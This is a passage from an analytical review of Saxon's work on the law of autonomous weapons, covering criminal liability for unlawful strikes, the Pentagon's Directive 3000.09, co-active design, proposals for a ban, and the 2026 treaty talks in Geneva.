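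Saxon wants legislatures to regulate police use of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the United States still had no government-wide policy on them, because the Pentagon's directive applies only to the Department of Defense and not to police forces, border agencies or the CIA.

The stricter rule may also spread to war. In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances. Saxon takes this to mean that soldiers should not kill an enemy they could capture. Several military lawyers, including Michael Schmitt, strongly criticised the guidance. Saxon notes that the Red Cross's own study of customary law contains no such rule, and that a 2003 NATO policy rejects any duty to use non-lethal force when lethal force is authorised.

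If states do adopt the rule, Saxon expects it to favour autonomous weapons, so a more humane rule could lead armies to delegate more decisions to machines. Trying to capture an armed enemy is dangerous for soldiers, but a machine that could judge when capture was possible could take that risk for them. Saxon thinks the law might then require armies to use such machines, and would forbid autonomous weapons that could not make this judgment.

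### Freedom of thought

Saxon resists this outcome by arguing that delegation burdens the freedom of thought and expression of soldiers and police officers. In his view, freedom of thought includes the ability to work out one's moral and legal responsibilities, an ability people develop by making hard decisions. A state that gives those decisions to machines restricts this freedom in practice, even though it bans no opinion.

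One objection is that nobody has to be a police officer. Saxon replies that society would still lose the skill, and that people can't waive a right when doing so would harm an important public interest. He cites a 2007 case in which the European Court held that Roma parents could not waive their right to be free from discrimination. He concedes that states may limit freedom of expression for reasons of national security.

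The argument about freedom of thought probably fails. The right protects people from a state that dictates or punishes their beliefs. An officer whose decision is given to a machine can still think about it, object to it and try to change the policy. A police chief who takes a decision away from a constable removes the same opportunity to exercise judgment, and nobody would say this violates the constable's freedom of thought.

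The argument also leads to a stronger conclusion than Saxon draws. He says that states may not restrict freedom of thought under any circumstances, so if delegation did restrict it, no number of lives saved could justify delegating even one such decision. Yet Saxon weighs the burden against the benefits and finds that it will "usually outweigh" them, which treats the right as allowing exceptions. He supports this weighing with laws on assisted dying, where dignity can prevail over the protection of life. But a patient who seeks help to die is making a choice about her own life, and a hostage in a police operation is not.

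### Who answers for an unlawful strike

To convict someone of a war crime, a court must find the required mental element, meaning what the accused intended or knew. Civilian deaths alone aren't enough. In his seventh chapter, Saxon explains that international courts set different standards for this element. At the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, it was generally enough that the accused knew of a substantial likelihood that the crime would occur. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), the accused must mean to bring the crime about or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". This excludes recklessness, which is consciously taking an unjustified risk.

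The difference matters for autonomous weapons because armies can measure their error rates. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon hits a civilian vehicle by mistake in 5% of attacks. A mistake in any one attack is unlikely, so an ICC prosecutor would struggle to win a conviction. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. It is unclear whether a court would consider each attack separately or the campaign as a whole, and a prosecutor would still have to show that a predicted mistake meets the definition of a particular crime.

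Saxon also says in a footnote that no treaty or customary rule makes it a crime to neglect feasible precautions, although an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm can be a crime. Decisions about precautions are among those he most wants people to keep making, yet a person can make them carelessly without committing a crime.

Suppose the loitering missile from the earlier example destroys the apartment building and kills twelve residents for a trivial military gain, violating the proportionality rule.

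Saxon thinks that designers who deliberately build a weapon that will break the law should be criminally liable. A programmer who makes an honest mistake has committed no crime. But people who know what they are contributing to cannot use their distance from the killing as a defence. In 1946, for example, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch of supplying the poison gas used at Auschwitz.

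Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, would fill this gap by holding the officer in charge of procurement criminally responsible when the weapon fails and nobody in the field is at fault. Saxon would accept changing the law this way for an officer who knowingly approved a flawed weapon or recklessly failed to check it. He rejects anything broader, because punishing people without a guilty mind undermines the presumption of innocence.

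Saxon thinks it would be relatively simple to convict the operator if she sent the missile over a crowded city knowing that it could not comply with the law there. If she never bothered to learn what the missile could do, he says her ignorance should not excuse her. He relies here on Schmitt's view that such an attack is criminal at least where courts accept a lower mental standard, but she might well escape conviction at the ICC. If she chose and programmed the weapon reasonably and it still went wrong, she is not guilty in any court.

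Saxon also worries that people who trust computers feel less responsible for the results, which could make criminal intent harder to establish. This seems a smaller problem than he suggests, because a court asks what the operator intended and knew. An operator can know what a weapon will do without feeling responsible for it.

**The commander.** To convict a superior under command responsibility, prosecutors must show that she had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crimes, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the perpetrators. At the ICC, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes, which the court's judges have interpreted as a negligence standard. A commander can therefore be guilty with a less culpable state of mind than the operator.

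Saxon expects electronic records to make it harder for commanders to claim they did not know what happened, although he admits that too much data can also hide important information. He argues that commanders should be liable if they could have switched the weapons off and did not. If a machine acts too fast for that, he says, they must still stop it as soon as practicable after learning of its misuse.

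But command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and a missile is not a subordinate whom a court can convict. Saxon's example is an officer who uses autonomous weapons for unlawful attacks. If the operator is innocent, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent, and everyone from the programmer to the commander may go free. However, anyone who knew of the first failure and launched the same missile over another city would be aware of the danger, which might be enough to convict them under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard.

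Saxon accepts that the law leaves this gap. He calls it "the price society pays" for treating accused people fairly, and denies that autonomous weapons will make it dramatically larger. He compares it with the case of Georg Klein, a German colonel who ordered an airstrike on a stolen fuel tanker in Afghanistan in 2009. The strike allegedly killed more than a hundred civilians, but German prosecutors declined to charge Klein because he had not known that civilians were there.

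In *Mind the Gap* (2015), by contrast, Human Rights Watch found significant obstacles to both direct and command responsibility. Saxon lists the lack of accountability among the group's reasons for seeking a ban. Brian Burridge, a retired air marshal who commanded British forces in Iraq, told a conference in 2014 that there was no accountability gap, because commanders are accountable for the weapons they deploy. War on the Rocks similarly describes the people who authorise force as accountable.

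Part of this dispute is about what "accountable" means. Burridge is right that somebody ordered the deployment, and an army can discipline or dismiss that person. But Human Rights Watch is right that a court may have nobody to convict. Saxon describes the existing law most accurately, though the Klein case shows only that the gap in accountability is old, not that it will stay small. Klein made one decision on bad information, whereas a fault in target-recognition software can cause the same mistake in every weapon that runs it.

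## Regulation by directive, by weapon design or by a ban

Because criminal courts act only after harm is done, governments, engineers and campaigners have looked for ways to control autonomous weapons before anyone uses them.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The directive also required realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials had to approve the most contentious weapons twice, before development began and again before troops received them. Ship defences such as the Phalanx did not need this approval if a person supervised them and they did not target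 people.

The directive has never contained a promise to keep a human in the loop, though people often describe it as one. Saxon wrote in his dissertation that, consistent with the directive, the United States was not developing robots that could attack people autonomously. But the directive allowed such robots if senior officials approved them. In 2018, US diplomats told other governments that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that no fixed level of human judgment suited every situation. On that reading, a commander who chooses when and where to launch a missile may already have exercised enough judgment.

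The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the central phrase. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Under both versions, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. The directive is an internal order that the department can rewrite or withdraw without asking Congress, so it gives other countries little assurance.

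### Two disputed phrases

Many other governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". According to *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, campaign groups developed it and several states then took it up. In the dissertation, Saxon predicts that both phrases "will be ineffective".

One of his reasons is that they are vague. At a UN meeting in 2015, Israel's delegation observed that even the states that used "meaningful human control" understood it differently. Ireland endorsed both "effective" and "meaningful" control, and Poland suggested extending the idea to "meaningful state control". Saxon asks whether "meaningful" describes what the person does or how the attack turns out. If it describes the outcome, a very sophisticated weapon might need almost no human control.

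But the laws of war already depend on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and commanders and courts manage to use them. A highly specific restriction can also fail, as Saxon concedes in a footnote, because engineers can redesign a weapon to avoid it.

Saxon also objects that neither phrase is a legal standard or has any basis in international law. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the law already requires meaningful human control, but not to a proposal for a treaty that would require it.

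Saxon's best objection is that arguing about the phrases distracts people from speed and design. An operator may have a veto that satisfies either phrase on paper but only half a second to use it. A treaty could address this by defining meaningful control to include enough time to decide. Saxon's own proposal would also need careful drafting, since someone would have to define which decisions involve "complex values".

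### Co-active design

Saxon would rather regulate how engineers build the weapon. He takes the idea of co-active design from Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, whom he interviewed in 2014. Engineers often divide a job into tasks for the machine and tasks for the person. Johnson and Bradshaw ask how the two can help each other with the same task. In outline, their method works like this:

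1. Break the job into small tasks and list what each one requires.
2. For each task, work out who can do it alone, and who could improve the other's work or catch the other's mistakes.
3. Build in whatever that help depends on. Each partner must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it.

Suppose a loitering missile is searching for a radar mounted on a truck. It picks up the signal, and its camera shows the truck parked beside a village market. The scene doesn't match the conditions planners approved, so the missile circles and alerts an officer. It sends her the picture, an estimate of how many people an attack would kill, and the time left before it runs out of fuel. She decides the harm would be excessive and tells the missile to follow the truck. Twenty minutes later the truck is on an empty road, and she approves the attack. The missile then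 detects a bus coming round the bend and warns her, and she calls off the attack.

A missile with a simple approval button would also have kept the officer in the loop, but she might have known only that it had found a radar. Johnson told Saxon that a machine able to detect when it was operating outside its design conditions could request more human supervision.

Saxon argues that co-active design would slow weapons to a speed at which people can apply the law. The weapon needs to slow down only when a person has to make a legal judgment. The missile in the example can search at any speed, as long as it waits when someone has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

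Some designs that share work between people and machines would still remove decisions that Saxon wants people to make. He describes software that might help swarm operators by reassigning vehicles' tasks without human intervention, while the operators update the overall plan less often. This reduces their workload, but if the reassigned tasks include choosing targets, people no longer make those choices.

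Johnson told Saxon in 2014 that "for decisions that matter, human judgment is better and faster", because people are better at recognising context. Saxon's claim that co-active weapons would perform better depends on this view. Johnson's view is much harder to defend as a general claim about today's machines.

Saxon also expects co-active weapons to reduce crime and make criminal law more effective. The second claim is more convincing. If the missile has shown the officer the market, she can't credibly deny knowing about it, and a record of the exchange would help a prosecutor prove that she knew. But an officer who wants to attack the market can still approve the strike, and a well-designed weapon will help her carry it out. She might also take the blame for a mistake that began with the machine's estimate.

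### A slower weapon against a faster enemy

One objection is that an army whose weapons wait for human decisions will lose to one whose weapons don't. Saxon accepts that armies have a logical military reason to want faster weapons and that none wants to fall behind. He quotes a US Army officer, Matt Dooley, who said in 2015 that the battlefield of 2025 would include robots "whether we invest in it or not".

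Saxon concedes in his conclusion that the benefits of co-active design "begin to recede" with each increase in speed. The publisher's description of *Fighting Machines* is bleaker. It says that speed and complexity will very soon make it impossible to keep human decision makers in the loop. If so, co-active design can't solve the problem unless something else leads armies to limit their weapons' speed.

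How damaging a pause is depends on the target. A ten-minute pause won't let a headquarters building escape, but it may give a mobile radar time to move. If a missile is twenty seconds from a ship, a thirty-second review would finish too late. But shooting down a missile over open sea seldom requires anyone to weigh civilian lives, so Saxon's argument gives little reason to insist on a review there.

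The objection is therefore most serious when targets move quickly among civilians. An army that stops to deliberate will miss some targets that a less careful enemy would hit. The laws of war already require sacrifices of this kind, and armies accept them partly because the same rules bind their enemies. A country that adopts co-active design on its own has no assurance that its enemies will be bound to do the same.

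### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons. According to Saxon, it and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argue that these weapons can't comply with the laws of war or human rights law, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable when the weapons fail.

Better technology could weaken the claim about compliance, but not the group's argument that governments that own these weapons will be tempted to use them outside agreed limits, and that the weapons will spread to others who accept no limits. It is easier to stop armies from acquiring a weapon than to supervise how they use it in battle.

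This is a serious problem for co-active design. The missile above the market already has almost everything it needs to attack by itself. Only an instruction to wait stops it, and an army that is losing a war could delete that instruction overnight. A ban would give armies less reason to develop and test the software in peacetime, but it would not entirely solve the problem, because they could also convert remotely controlled drones into autonomous ones.

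Saxon's replies to Human Rights Watch, about compassion and what software may one day be able to do, don't answer this argument. Critics also say that machines can't read people's intentions. Soldiers often can't either, and whether a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting depends more on conduct than on state of mind. But telling an attacker from a boy chasing a ball still takes some understanding of intentions.

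Others argue that a ban would itself cause deaths. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher think it would deprive armed forces of a valuable tool for obeying the law. Marco Sassòli, a law professor, thinks weapons that don't rely on a decision made in the moment may be more likely to respect the law. Saxon notes that this view depends on engineers being able to make such weapons as accurate as the average soldier.

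Saxon accepts some uses of autonomous weapons, but his proposals amount to a ban on one kind. He wants states to make it a crime to design, manufacture, buy, trade or use an autonomous weapon that lacks a co-active design for judgments involving complex values. In his conclusion, he calls the damage that fully autonomous lethal weapons do to dignity "too high a price" when such values are at stake. Read literally, the proposed crime would cover a radar-hunting missile built only for empty deserts, even though Saxon thinks an army could lawfully use it there.

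The International Committee of the Red Cross also combines a ban with regulation. Since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. It would restrict the rest to certain kinds of targets, limit how long, how widely and how often they can attack, and allow them only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

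Saxon and the Red Cross would both allow the missile in the desert. But the Red Cross would forbid an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers there, while Saxon might accept one that could recognise surrender. The Red Cross's limits also seem easier to check, because investigators would only have to compare a mission's area and duration with a rule, not judge how well an officer and a computer worked together. Limits on the number of attacks would leave people with fewer decisions to make at once, which is much of what Saxon hopes to achieve by slowing weapons down.

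### What states and manufacturers would owe

Saxon argues that existing law obliges states to ensure that people can take part in decisions about complex values. In chapter 8 of the dissertation, he lists seven duties that follow from this obligation. Besides the new crime, they include recording commanders' decisions and refusing to transfer autonomous weapons to anyone unable or unwilling to use them lawfully.

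Legal review would begin early, because Article 36 applies to the study and development of a weapon as well as its purchase. Lawyers could then raise problems while engineers can still fix them. Saxon would require designers, manufacturers and procurement officers to record every decision about whether a new weapon can comply with the law. He would also have armed forces monitor weapons constantly after the review, because complex systems can interact in ways their makers did not expect.

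Peter Margulies, a law professor, argues that states must keep the weapons' software up to date, but an update may change the behaviour that lawyers approved when they reviewed the weapon. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a review was any good. The Red Cross suggests that states share their review procedures but, for confidentiality, not their decisions. Outsiders would then know that a state had a procedure, but not whether it had ever rejected a weapon.

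Saxon supports the wider duty of care with cases in which states failed to prevent harm. Britain, though neutral in the American Civil War, failed to stop the construction of a Confederate warship, the *Alabama*. Albania failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters. These cases show that a state can be liable for carelessness, but they do not establish how it must design a weapon.

The destruction of the Iranian airliner in 1988 is a closer comparison. Saxon blames the accident partly on the design of the *Vincennes*'s combat system, whose console display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iran nearly $132 million without admitting liability, so the payment is weak evidence of a legal duty. The accident is much better evidence that co-active design could save lives.

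Saxon would borrow three principles from environmental law for cases where nobody can prove exactly who was at fault. The preventive principle requires states to act before damage occurs and to take more care with more dangerous activities. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in 2009 to a Romanian gold mine that used sodium cyanide, even though nobody had proved that the chemical caused the illnesses in question. The third principle requires the polluter to pay for the damage.

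Saxon adapts this last principle to weapons as "Major Contractor pays". The F-35 fighter, for example, has 300,000 parts from more than 1,400 suppliers, and a victim could hardly discover which part had failed. Saxon would let victims claim compensation from the main manufacturer, which could then sue the supplier responsible.

This would spare victims only part of an impossible investigation. The laws of war permit some civilian deaths, so a claimant would still have to show that the weapon had malfunctioned or that the attack was unlawful. Saxon also says that manufacturers could pass the cost on to their customers, which would weaken the incentive to build safer weapons. American courts have been unsympathetic to such claims. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence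 system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the lawsuit.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty through which they banned blinding lasers. In 2025 the convention's expert group discussed a draft containing the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American wording with the competing wording and is at least as vague as either. The group agreed on a text in September 2026, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty group Lex International, calls the text heavily watered down.

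The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

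Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

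The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

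Support is much broader at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but the majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997.

Saxon's proposals depend less on these talks than a ban does. Five of his seven duties call for national legislation, which any country could pass without waiting for Russia or the United States. But neither national laws nor a treaty among willing states would slow the weapons of a country that stayed out. Russia never joined the landmine ban, for example, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.
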